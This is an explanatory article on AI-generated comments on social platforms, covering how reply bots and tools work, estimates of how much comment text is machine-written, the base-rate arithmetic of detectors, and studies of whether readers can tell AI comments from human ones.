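# AI-generated comments on social platforms and the difficulty of telling people from machines online

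## What AI-generated comments are and how they are made

An AI-generated comment is a reply under a post, video or article that a language model wrote wholly or almost wholly, no matter who posted it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce more text that plausibly continues or answers it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used language models to write replies on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, LinkedIn and elsewhere. Some use them to correct their grammar, and others to promote a cryptocurrency site from a thousand accounts at once. The comment itself seldom carries any sign that a model was used. Users call most of this activity "bots", a word that covers several quite different arrangements.

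### From spelling correction to labelled bots

In an ordinary thread, a homeowner might ask a local group whether a heat pump is worth the money and get five replies. A retired plumber types one, and the phone corrects the spelling. A neighbour who learned English as an adult describes two winters' experience and has a chatbot smooth the grammar before posting. Another member, who has never owned a heat pump, pastes the question into a chatbot and posts the answer unchanged. The fourth reply recommends a brand of thermostat and comes from an account with a woman's name and photograph, but software runs the account and nobody approved the text. The fifth comes from an account labelled as a bot, which answers because somebody in the thread tagged it.

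The neighbour's reply is AI-assisted, meaning that a person drafted or directed it and a language model edited, translated or extended it. The pasted answer and the thermostat plug are both AI-generated, though a person posted one and software posted the other. An account that posts through software without a person approving each post is an automated account, or bot, whether or not it is labelled. Reddit tags permitted bots "[App]" so that "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person", according to its chief executive, Steve Huffman, quoted in Social Media Today. On X, users can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, into a conversation, and it answers under its own name. *@GrokSet* (2026) is a dataset of such exchanges.

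Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, divide this range into four stages. In the first, the writer consults a model for ideas or an outline and then writes the text alone. In the second, alteration, the model changes the grammar, phrasing or tone of a human draft. In the third, the model also adds an idea or a line that the author neither supplied nor checked. In the fourth, it expands a topic or a brief instruction into the whole text. They studied posts, but the stages also fit comments.

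The boundary between altering and adding is softer in use than on paper. Joos and colleagues took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models rework each one under four instructions, from a bare "Refine this post" to a request for one additional idea. Across the 48 results the word count rose by 42% on average and the number of paragraphs by 92%. The request for a new idea pulls those averages up, and the bare request changed the posts least, by about 10% averaged over eight measures of the text. Still, a person who wanted only a polish may get back a longer and differently arranged text, and somebody unsure of their English is badly placed to notice. LinkedIn moved towards the lighter end in July 2026: it withdrew a tool called "enhance your post" and substituted a proofreader that leaves the user's voice alone, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’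 button*, reported. ("AI slop" is the platforms' and users' word for low-value text or media that people produce with AI in bulk.)

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades texts by how they were produced. G0 means no generative AI was used, G1 covers autocomplete and small suggestions, G2 is generation from a simple prompt, G3 is generation from a detailed prompt, G4 involves back-and-forth conversation, and G5 uses a multi-step pipeline. A higher level does not always mean the person contributed less. Someone who revises a comment with a chatbot over six drafts has reached G4 and may have shaped every sentence, while a G2 comment can come from a five-word prompt with no further thought.

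AI's role in a comment is better described on two dimensions than one. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) adopts its definition of AI-mediated communication from Hancock and colleagues, who distinguish magnitude, how much AI changes a message, from autonomy, how far it works without the sender's supervision. The pasted heat-pump answer is high in magnitude and low in autonomy, while the thermostat plug is high in both.

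### Who wrote it, who posted it, who believes it

A dispute over whether a comment is "real" can be about who wrote the words, who or what runs the account, or whether a person holds the view expressed. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

In the simplest case, a person uses a model to smooth the grammar of a comment on their own account. The model wrote some of the words, but the opinion is sincere. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, has had to deal with many such people. A moderator there, who posts as dang, once wrote that the site would be better off with a non-native speaker's original words, but that a nervous newcomer could not know this and needed gentle treatment. The site's guidelines now ban both generated and AI-edited comments. In March 2026 dang explained that the ban on editing was meant to protect users who fix their spelling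 with ChatGPT and then get abuse for it. One user replied that the line is very hard to draw, and asked whether requesting synonyms for a word would count. Another pointed out that light corrections leave no trace, so the AI comments people notice may be a small and unrepresentative part of the total. The dispute was about wording rather than whether the commenters were human or sincere.

A person and a model can both contribute to the wording of a comment. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text, distinguishes the creator of a text from its editor, which gives four classes: human text, model text, human text that a model polished, and model text reworked to pass as human. The paper acknowledges that real comments can go through more rounds of writing and editing.

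A comment can be insincere even when no AI is involved. In *Replymer*, Belogubov advertises a service in which people write replies recommending customers' products in conversations on Reddit, X and LinkedIn. The founder's reason for using human writers is commercial: readers have tired of AI messages, and human replies "simply perform better". Such a reply would pass a check for AI text, and might pass a check that a person runs the account, even though the enthusiasm is paid for.

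Platforms' rules differ partly because they address different questions. The Hacker News rule concerns the wording of comments. According to a report that Slashdot carried in March 2026, Reddit verifies that suspicious accounts have a human behind them but does not ban comments written with AI, though the volunteer moderators of individual communities may. LinkedIn comes closest to addressing sincerity. Its editorial head, Laura Lorenzetti, allowed AI help with writing but told users that "your posts and comments need to represent your voice and your perspectives", as quoted by Social Media Today.

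Statistics about inauthentic accounts are easily mistaken for statistics about machine-written comments. In November 2026, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV asked in a headline how often a bot writes the comments people scroll past. Its report, *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), cited a company that had studied talk about Georgia's race for governor. The company estimated that in some periods, including debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. This figure doesn't measure how the replies were written. A paid campaigner can type every word on a fake profile by hand, and a sincere voter can paste in a paragraph from ChatGPT, so the share written by a language model could be well above or well below a quarter.

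### How software produces a comment

Making an AI-generated comment involves choosing a post, writing a reply and publishing it. Software can do all of these steps or only some.

To write a comment, a program passes the text of the post to a language model, usually with a persona, a short description of the person the reply should seem to come from. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) describes a research version of this process. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o write persona descriptions from a sample of 100 user replies, then gave models a persona and a real social media message and asked for a one-sentence response. Eight of their nine models had only four to eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Models of that size run on a good desktop computer, so an operator doesn't need to go through an AI company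 that might notice the traffic and cut it off.

There are three main ways to post AI-generated comments. A program can use the platform's application programming interface (API), which lets other software read and post on the platform. A program can also control a web browser and click through the site as a visitor would. Or a person can copy the text and paste it in. Pasting by hand is slow, but it leaves the platform with far less evidence of automation because a person opened the page and pressed the button.

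Commercial products package these steps. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that they are called "reply guy tools", after the slang for a man who answers everything a stranger posts. He described their typical output on X as generic, banal commentary, often ending with a question to get the post's author to reply.

An early example was also called ReplyGuy. Belogubov built it before turning to human writers, and 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products* described how it worked in 2024. A customer entered a company name and web address, and the software suggested keywords for finding suitable conversations. It then wrote replies that mentioned the product and posted them from what the company called its "pool of high quality Twitter and Reddit accounts". Customers could also connect their own accounts, so a real business might never have read the individual replies posted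 from its account. Reddit told 404 Media that it treats such activity as spam or content manipulation, and it had banned most of the accounts that Belogubov displayed as examples.

The product has since made part of the process manual. AI Agent Store's directory entry *ReplyGuy* lists automation as an option only for Twitter. On Reddit and LinkedIn, the customer reviews a suggested reply, then copies and posts it by hand. Other tools are designed for individual users. Naranjo's *Replify* describes a browser add-on that places a button beside each post. The user picks a tone, such as witty or sarcastic, and gets a finished reply, which they can edit before posting. A reply posted unedited is an AI-generated comment from an account run by a person.

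Some people edit AI-generated comments to disguise them. Biddulph (2026), in *What Is an AI Generated Blog Comment?*, reproduced four comments from a blog about blogging. Each picks out a detail or two of an article and offers praise, and one then recommends a directory of film and games sites. Biddulph believes that the senders used AI for most of the work, then added the blogger's first name or replaced half the text. None of the senders confirmed this, and a person carefully writing flattering comments without AI would write in much the same way.

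### What changed from the template bots of the 2010s

Automated accounts are older than language models. The bots of the 2010s followed fixed instructions, such as posting a link, following certain accounts or repeating a slogan. They could flood a conversation, but *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes them as generally unable to keep up a realistic persona, post convincing content or talk naturally with other accounts. The bots' comments came from templates, so the same sentence appeared under thousands of unrelated posts, and a search for it exposed the whole set.

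A language model can word every reply differently, refer to what the post said, and respond when somebody answers. Yang and Menczer also stress how accessible these models are. Operators give instructions in ordinary language, so running a bot takes less skill than it did, and they pay very little for large volumes of text.

ChatGPT refuses some requests with a stock message, and careless operators let their bots post the refusals. In an early case study, Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, and the researchers used those links to find 1,140 accounts, which they named the "fox8" botnet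 after one of the sites.

The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used selfies from other people's pages, followed one another and kept a balanced mix of activity, with replies making up 36% of an average account's tweets. The network came to light through a mistake that a simple filter would have prevented, so it is better evidence that such networks existed by early 2023 than of what a competent one looks like.

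Some spammers still use templates. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports that in July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, complained of a spammer known for the line "This guy is a great trader", who had changed methods 40 times in six months as the company blocked each one. A fixed sentence is apparently still profitable if the operator varies everything around it.

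### Why people do it

People post AI-generated comments for several reasons. Bier said that most of the 42,000 reply-automating accounts X had just removed were posting commentary about AI to gain followers and then offers of paid promotion. Some people are paid directly, as when apps paid users for their posts on X. Companies and their agents want to sell products, and Vivek (2026) reported in *Reddit’s AI is hunting brands* that some now plant recommendations on Reddit to reach chatbots as well as human customers, since ChatGPT or Gemini may later repeat them. Others want political influence, and the Georgia report that WSB-TV covered found potentially inauthentic accounts attacking both candidates for governor. Many people just want to save effort, and Social Media Today observed that LinkedIn had encouraged them with a "Rewrite with AI" prompt in the box where they write. Some want help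 with a language or with writing, like the users the Hacker News moderator hoped to protect.

Each motive's share of AI-generated comments is unclear. Bier said 99.99% of X's spam was economically motivated, but the figure seems to be more emphasis than measurement. It also covers only spam, which excludes comments from people who just wanted AI to fix their grammar.

### Error rates and the base rate

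A detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Evaluating a detector, or a human reader doing the same task, requires two error measures and one fact about the comments.

Suppose a thread holds 1,000 comments and a language model wrote 100 of them. The base rate, the actual share of comments written by AI, is 10%. A detector flags 80 of the 100 AI comments, so its true positive rate is 80%. It also flags 45 of the 900 human comments, so its false positive rate is 5%. Those same 45 mistakes make up 36% of the 125 flagged comments a moderator would see.

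The second percentage depends heavily on the base rate, even when the detector stays exactly the same:

| AI comments among 1,000 | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flagged comments that people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (base rate 50%) | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 100 (base rate 10%) | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 (base rate 2%) | 16 | 49 | 75% |

The share of comments that a detector flags is therefore not the share that AI wrote. With 20 AI comments in the thread, the detector flags 65 in all, or 6.5%, more than three times the true figure. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this:

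base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%. When AI comments are rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If an analyst assumed a rate of 6% instead of 5%, the same 65 flags would give an estimate of about 0.7%. If a reader merely guesses, the true and false positive rates are equal, so the divisor is zero and the flags can't be used to estimate how much AI text there is.

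All of this depends on what counts as AI. Suppose that another 150 comments in the thread with 100 AI-generated ones came from people who had a chatbot polish their drafts. Counting those as AI raises the base rate from 10% to 25%, while counting them as human makes every polished comment that the detector flags a false positive.

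## How much of what people read in comment sections is AI-generated

In the spring of 2026, a commercial detector flagged as AI-generated about 2% of the longer replies that a group of volunteers came across on Reddit. The rate for longer comments on LinkedIn was probably between 20% and 30%. Comparable figures for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram don't seem to exist. These figures are based on flagged text, so detector errors can make them too high or too low. They also leave out short comments, which are the majority on Reddit and probably elsewhere.

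### Reddit, Medium and Quora from 2022 to 2024

The first large counts cover the period around ChatGPT's release and are already out of date. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024 on Reddit, the blogging site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora. They tested several detectors on text from 12 language models, then ran the best one over the posts. The share it flagged as AI-generated rose from 1.77% to 37.03% on Medium and from 2.06% to 38.95% on Quora, but only from 1.31% to 2.45% on Reddit.

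A figure as low as Reddit's is very sensitive to false positives. Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 80% flags 3% of the comments in a thread. If its false positive rate is 1%, the correction given earlier puts the true share at (3% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 2.5%. If its false positive rate is 3%, the estimate drops to zero, because the detector would flag just as many comments in a thread written entirely by people.

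The share of posts that Sun and colleagues' detector flagged in January 2022 gives a rough idea of its false positive rate. ChatGPT did not exist then and few people had a language model to write posts for them, so most of the 1.31% flagged on Reddit was presumably human writing. Subtracting that share and assuming, for illustration, a true positive rate of 80% lowers Reddit's figure from 2.45% to about 1.4%. The same correction raises Medium's figure from 37% to about 45%, because the detector would have missed far more AI posts there than the number of human posts it wrongly flagged.

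*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) has the largest count of AI-generated comments from those years. It began with 38.1 million comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. It kept only the 9.0 million, about a quarter, that had at least 250 tokens (words or word fragments), which is somewhat under 200 words. It then scored these with Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how closely a text's wording follows a language model's predictions, and counted a comment as AI-generated only if the estimated probability was at least 0.99.

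Most communities had few comments flagged as AI-generated in most months. The share peaked at 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience, both in July 2023, but never passed 1.28% in r/politics. Communities on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had hardly any. About 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments.

The highest peak, 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023, is the least convincing. The detector had been flagging comments there since before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues read some of those early comments and found repetitive text with little punctuation, which they attributed to older text-generating software. It seems at least as likely that teenagers were pasting the same phrase repeatedly, since repetition makes text easy to predict.

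Lowering the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.95 for counting text as AI-generated doubled the overall estimate, so the researchers make no claim about the exact share of AI text on Reddit. Their results are better evidence of where and when AI-generated comments clustered.

In 76 of 102 combinations of community and month, there was no consistent difference in upvotes minus downvotes between comments flagged as AI-generated and unflagged ones. In 25 of the other 26, the flagged comments scored higher, most often in a community for relationship advice. But the comparison matched comments only by community and month, so readers may have been rewarding length or a popular author. Flagged comments were longer, averaging 339 words against 265 in the support communities. Some of the r/teenagers results also date from before ChatGPT.

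### What volunteers saw in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI detection. Its browser extension checks posts as the user scrolls past them, and some users agreed to share the results. PPC Land describes the company's July 2026 report, which covers 1,002,627 posts and comments from five platforms. Pangram counted each item once and excluded anything under 50 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share that the detector classed as fully AI-generated between April and June:

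| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These rates combine posts with the comments under them, but the two differ greatly on Reddit. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, and Pangram classed 98.1% of them as human-written. It classed 11.6% of top-level posts as AI-generated. Even when they were of similar length, a post was 5.25 times as likely to be AI-generated as a reply.

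On LinkedIn, the AI-generated shares of posts and comments are much closer. A post was 1.35 times as likely as a comment to be AI-generated, but when the two were the same length, the comment was slightly more likely to be. Pangram attributes LinkedIn's high rates to people readily letting AI speak for them "in professional settings that are associated with their real identity", according to an extract reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*. LinkedIn's own AI writing prompt may also have encouraged them.

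Tubefilter's *40% of LinkedIn posts are AI slop* (2026) gives 30% as the rate for LinkedIn comments, but that figure covers all items of 50 to 250 words, including short posts. According to PPC Land, the detector flagged 13.8% of all items, and LinkedIn supplied about a third of the items and 62% of the flagged ones. This implies a rate of about 26% for LinkedIn as a whole. That is oddly below both LinkedIn figures in the table, so the published numbers presumably rest on somewhat different counts. A rough estimate for LinkedIn comments alone is 20% to 30%, allowing for this discrepancy and the unknown number of comments among the items.

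### How far to trust Pangram's figures

Pangram reports a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, nearly all of the flagged Reddit replies would be wholly or partly AI-generated. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2025 University of Chicago study that found "essentially zero" false positives and false negatives for Pangram on medium-length to long passages. Shorter comments, such as a 60-word reply, may be harder to judge.

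For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, a freely available model from the same company, over archived web pages. It flagged about 1% of the .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT. Open Pangram isn't the model in the browser extension, so this doesn't refute the company's figure, but it is some reason to test the extension's model separately. An easy way would be to run it over Reddit replies from 2021 and see how often it flags human writing.

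Even without that test, one can estimate the true share under different assumed error rates. Pangram's 98.1% leaves at most 1.9% of Reddit replies flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human replies and catches 80% of AI ones, the true share is about 1.1%. If it never flags a human reply but catches only half of the AI ones, the true share is 3.8%. The share stays in the low single digits unless the detector misses most AI replies. The LinkedIn figures are much less sensitive to false positives, since most of the flags would be correct even if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written text.

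Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result, since finding a lot of AI text on a platform gives people a reason to buy its detector. It has a partnership with Substack, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and Substack had the lowest rate of AI text in long posts of the five platforms. PPC Land reports that a competing detection company also found a lot of AI text on LinkedIn, classing 53.7% of 3,368 long posts as likely AI in January 2026. But those posts came from 99 influential profiles, and the competitor has the same commercial interest.

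LinkedIn disputes what such figures mean. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, a spokesperson said that AI "can be used to beat the blank page problem" and that the company works to reduce "low quality, automated or generic content". Srinivasan, a LinkedIn executive, said similarly in Fortune (2026) that many people refine their own thoughts with AI. The objection has some merit, because a detector analyzes only the finished text and can't tell a member who gave a chatbot two paragraphs of notes from one who typed "write something supportive". But it is no reason to think that Pangram has miscounted the texts a model worded.

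### Whether machine-written answers piled up on Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki (September 2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied communities such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, where a chatbot could plausibly answer the questions. Activity there had held up since ChatGPT's release, and they wanted to know whether machine-written posts and answers were making up for a loss of human ones.

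For the answers, the researchers scored 223,775 comments of at least 200 characters from 149 communities. The comments dated from either January 2021 to November 2022 or January 2024 to November 2025. The researchers calculated how much the average detector score changed between the two periods in informational communities, then subtracted the change in hobby communities such as r/knitting. If a detector always scores one community's style of writing slightly too high, the error appears in both periods and cancels out. They did not label any individual comment as AI.

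The study found no extra rise in machine-like comments in informational communities compared with hobby ones. Binoculars, the detector that coped better with comments, gave an estimated growth in AI share that was 0.5 percentage points smaller in the informational communities (95% confidence interval from 3.0 points smaller to 2.2 points larger). Fast-DetectGPT gave a difference of 5.7 points in the same direction, which Binoculars did not reproduce. The AI share of posts, however, grew by about two to three points more in the informational communities.

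This doesn't measure how many Reddit comments are AI-generated, because the subtraction also removes any rise the two groups share. If AI comments had risen from zero to 15% in both r/legaladvice and r/knitting, the result would be zero. Hobby communities may also contain AI comments. The control group included r/Coffee and r/mechanicalkeyboards, where people discuss what to buy, which makes them natural places for the product promoters described earlier.

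The detectors also missed many AI-generated comments. To test them, Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models reply to real Reddit posts. Binoculars separated the replies of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 from human comments reasonably well, but not those of DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2. Comments actually posted in 2024 and 2025 scored almost the same as those from before ChatGPT. This could mean that very few were AI-generated, or that many came from models whose replies score like human ones.

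### Why the figures differ

Some differences between platforms are surely real. Sun and colleagues used the same detector for every platform and still found 37% on Medium and 2.45% on Reddit. Other differences come from what researchers counted and how they selected it.

Every study that looked at comments set a minimum length, because detectors do poorly on short text. Ibrahim and Zaki's minimum of 200 characters, about two sentences, was the lowest, but only 44% of the sampled comments in informational communities and 27% in hobby communities met it in 2024 and 2025. 404 Media reasoned that short comments would be more human than long ones because people usually won't bother to generate a reply of a few words. That seems right for people who paste text from a chatbot, but software that replies automatically requires no effort for each reply, and it often writes only a sentence or two. The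 studies therefore leave out much of what these tools write, and the true rate among all comments could be higher or lower than the rate among long ones.

On Reddit, the AI-generated share of top-level posts is 11.6%, about six times the share among replies. News reports often give a platform's rate for posts as though it also covered comments.

Researchers who work from an archive count what people and programs wrote, including comments that hardly anyone read. Pangram's extension counts what appeared on its volunteers' screens after moderation and filtering. Srinivasan told LinkedIn users that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, and those would never reach Pangram's volunteers. Pangram's method doesn't quite measure exposure either, because it counts each item once. A comment that one volunteer scrolled past has the same weight as one that hundreds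 read.

The comments people see may also depend on who they are. Meta announced in March 2025 that it would use a new AI system to rank the comments shown to Instagram users. In *You See It, They Don't*, Nutakki, Kempermann and Weber (2026) set up four accounts that differed in gender and political leaning to study whether they were shown different comments. If so, two people who open the same post could see different proportions of AI text.

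Pangram classed 23.9% of the long articles on X as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted, according to PPC Land. Counting the mixed articles raises the AI share from about a quarter to nearly half.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the company's figures are a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector probably dislike AI text and so block or mute those who post it. That is plausible, but the sample may also be biased the other way. People whose feeds are full of AI text have the most reason to install a detector, and they may follow the marketers and technology commentators who use AI most. It's impossible to tell from the sample alone which effect is larger.

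A random sample avoids this problem. Researchers have drawn very large random samples of web pages, but not of comments. Bestvater and colleagues found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, and in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Both teams sampled the web archive Common Crawl and used Open Pangram.

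The main difference in method is that Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for false positives and false negatives. Visokay and colleagues also covered all languages, required at least 500 characters and weighted their sample to match the archive. The correction probably doesn't account for the whole gap. With a false positive rate of 1%, Open Pangram would have to detect fewer than two in five AI pages for the correction alone to raise the estimate from 10% to 24%. Covering all languages doesn't help to explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

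Estimates can differ this widely even with a random sample and the same detector, so the comment figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Visokay and colleagues also found that error rates varied with the kind of page. Open Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on .com sites. An error rate measured on essays or news articles is therefore a poor guide to a detector's error rate on Reddit replies.

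### YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X

Pangram's report doesn't cover YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. On X, the detector flagged 10.0% of items, but that rate combines posts with replies. A team at Rutgers University is studying AI content in volunteers' X and LinkedIn feeds with its own browser extension, *Social AI Feed Detector*.

Several published figures measure AI content or bot activity, but not the share of comments that are AI-generated. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that 19% of misleading posts on YouTube contained AI-generated content, compared with 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. These percentages describe only posts selected for being false or misleading, not the comments underneath, and on YouTube the AI content is in the videos. Fortune (2026) cited figures from the internet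 company Cloudflare in which bots made 61.9% of requests, but a bot can request a page without posting anything on it.

Community Notes, the short corrections that contributors attach to other people's posts on X, allow AI-written text to be counted without a detector. Since July 2025, X has let people submit AI-written notes through software, and these AI contributors are identifiable. Indicator counted their notes and found that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all the notes visible on the platform in the first three weeks of May 2026. Notes are a special case, since X invited the automation and shows only notes that enough users rate as helpful. Ordinary replies carry no record of whether a person or an AI wrote them.

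## How well people can tell AI comments from human ones

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the imitation game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A questioner exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. At some point a machine takes the man's place, and it passes if the questioner can't tell it from the woman.

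Language models now pass versions of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the person 73% of the time.

People reading a comment thread have less evidence to go on than the participants in that test did. Many comments are only a sentence or two long, and most readers never ask the author anything. Participants also knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine, whereas a reader doesn't know whether AI wrote 2% or 30% of the comments in a thread. In experiments more like reading comments, most people do a little better than guessing, but not well enough to judge a single comment reliably. Some people who use chatbots heavily for writing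 do far better, at least with whole articles.

### Discrimination and bias

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes an early experiment in something like a real thread, conducted at the University of Notre Dame. People and bots discussed politics on a private server on Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. The bots had ten personas, based on earlier accounts that had succeeded in spreading misinformation. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 each ran the bots for one four-day round. The participants knew that bots were present but not how many. After each round they said which accounts they thought were bots, and they were right 42% of the time.

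In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the choice of persona affected participants' judgments much more than the choice of model. Two of the personas they detected least often portrayed women who shared political opinions and were organized and capable of strategic thinking. The comparison of models is weaker because participants may have become better at detecting AI, or more careless, from one round to the next.

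An accuracy of 42% sounds worse than tossing a coin, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts were bots and how readily participants suspected one. Discrimination is the ability to tell the two kinds apart. Bias is a general tendency to give one answer. Someone who calls every comment AI catches every AI comment and learns nothing, since their true positive rate and false positive rate are both 100%. Accuracy mixes discrimination with bias, and it also depends on the base rate:

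accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose one reader calls everything AI, another calls everything human, and a third flags 60% of AI comments and 20% of human ones. Their accuracy would be:

| Reader | 10% of comments are AI | 50% are AI | 75% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything AI | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Calls everything human | 90% | 50% | 25% |
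| Flags 60% of AI and 20% of human comments | 78% | 70% | 65% |

Only the third reader has any skill at telling AI comments from human ones, yet one of the other two scores higher whenever the comments in a thread are mostly AI or mostly human. The gap between the true and false positive rates is a better measure of skill. It is 40 percentage points for the third reader in every thread and zero for the other two.

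In an earlier Turing test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant chatted with a single partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human only 67% of the time. This gap shows that they could distinguish the two slightly, despite the paper's title. They were also suspicious enough to mistake real people for machines a third of the time.

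### Reddit threads

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested people on whole discussions. They collected real conversations from Reddit and had either Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o write a conversation of the same length and structure under the same post. Participants saw the two side by side and picked the human one. Because every pair contained one of each, guessing would give 50%, and a general suspicion of AI would not affect the score. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks were right 61% of the time.

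Readers were more accurate with GPT-4o (66%) than with Llama 3 (56%). The researchers suggest this is because Llama's output is less polished and Meta probably trained it on social media conversations. Thread length had no consistent effect. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and fell to near chance at 16, but only the difference between one comment and eight was statistically significant. The drop at 16 may be noise, or readers may have got tired.

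Bouleimen and colleagues point out that an error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. That threshold comes from Turing's prediction of how machines would do after five minutes of questioning, so it has little bearing on people who compare two finished threads. Participants in their study only read the threads, whereas those in the Notre Dame experiment took part in the discussions. The task was also easier than ordinary reading in one respect, since Reddit users don't have a human version of the thread for comparison.

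### Newer models and shorter texts

Joos and colleagues' LinkedIn experiment, published in November 2026, used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside the small open model Gemma 3. The models reworked human drafts rather than writing posts from scratch. The 214 participants judged one post at a time and were right in 49% of 856 judgments. Joos and colleagues concluded that readers can't reliably tell when AI has reworked a post.

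That figure understates how well readers could tell the posts apart. Each person saw three altered posts and one human post, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%, but these readers usually assumed that a person had written the post. They called 43% of the altered posts AI, compared with 22% of the human ones. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 55% of the time, or 63% excluding "don't know" answers. That is close to the result for Reddit threads, even though the AI had only edited the text here.

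Readers recognised Claude's edits 49% of the time and Gemma's 37% of the time. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't help. Readers flagged 45% of those posts, compared with 39% when the models were told simply to refine the text.

In experiments with more than 3,800 people, Zhao and colleagues measured how well people could tell AI answers from human ones, separately from bias. Participants saw two short written answers, one human and one AI, to a question about a story involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They had to pick out either the AI's answer or the human's. The measure, d′, is zero for someone who can't tell the two apart and rises with skill. For GPT-4's answers, d′ was 1.36 when people looked for the AI answer and 1.10 when they looked for the human one. For GPT-5's, the figures fell to 0.77 and 0.27. It is odd that the instruction mattered, since finding one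 answer in a pair also identifies the other. People may have a clearer idea of what AI sounds like than of what a person sounds like.

GPT-5's answers still differed from human ones in ways that readers missed. A simple statistical model that compared features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source in 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and about 93% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 also told the answers apart much better than the human participants did, with a d′ of about 2. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025) describes a similar contrast on Reddit. Software clearly separated GPT-4's imitations of political comments from the originals, but the researchers found samples hard to tell apart by eye. They didn't test this with other readers.

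Some studies find that people can't tell AI text from human text at all. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that people gave human and AI news text almost identical ratings, whichever of six models had written the AI text. But its published counts are inconsistent, because 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people can't give a median of 12 per person. The study deserves less weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

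Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people do not reliably beat chance. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%. This is partly because the review based each margin of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts they judged. In one study, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the review treats that result as inconclusive because there were only two raters. Several other studies had fewer than ten. The review shows that many experiments were too small to rule out guessing, but it does not establish that people guess.

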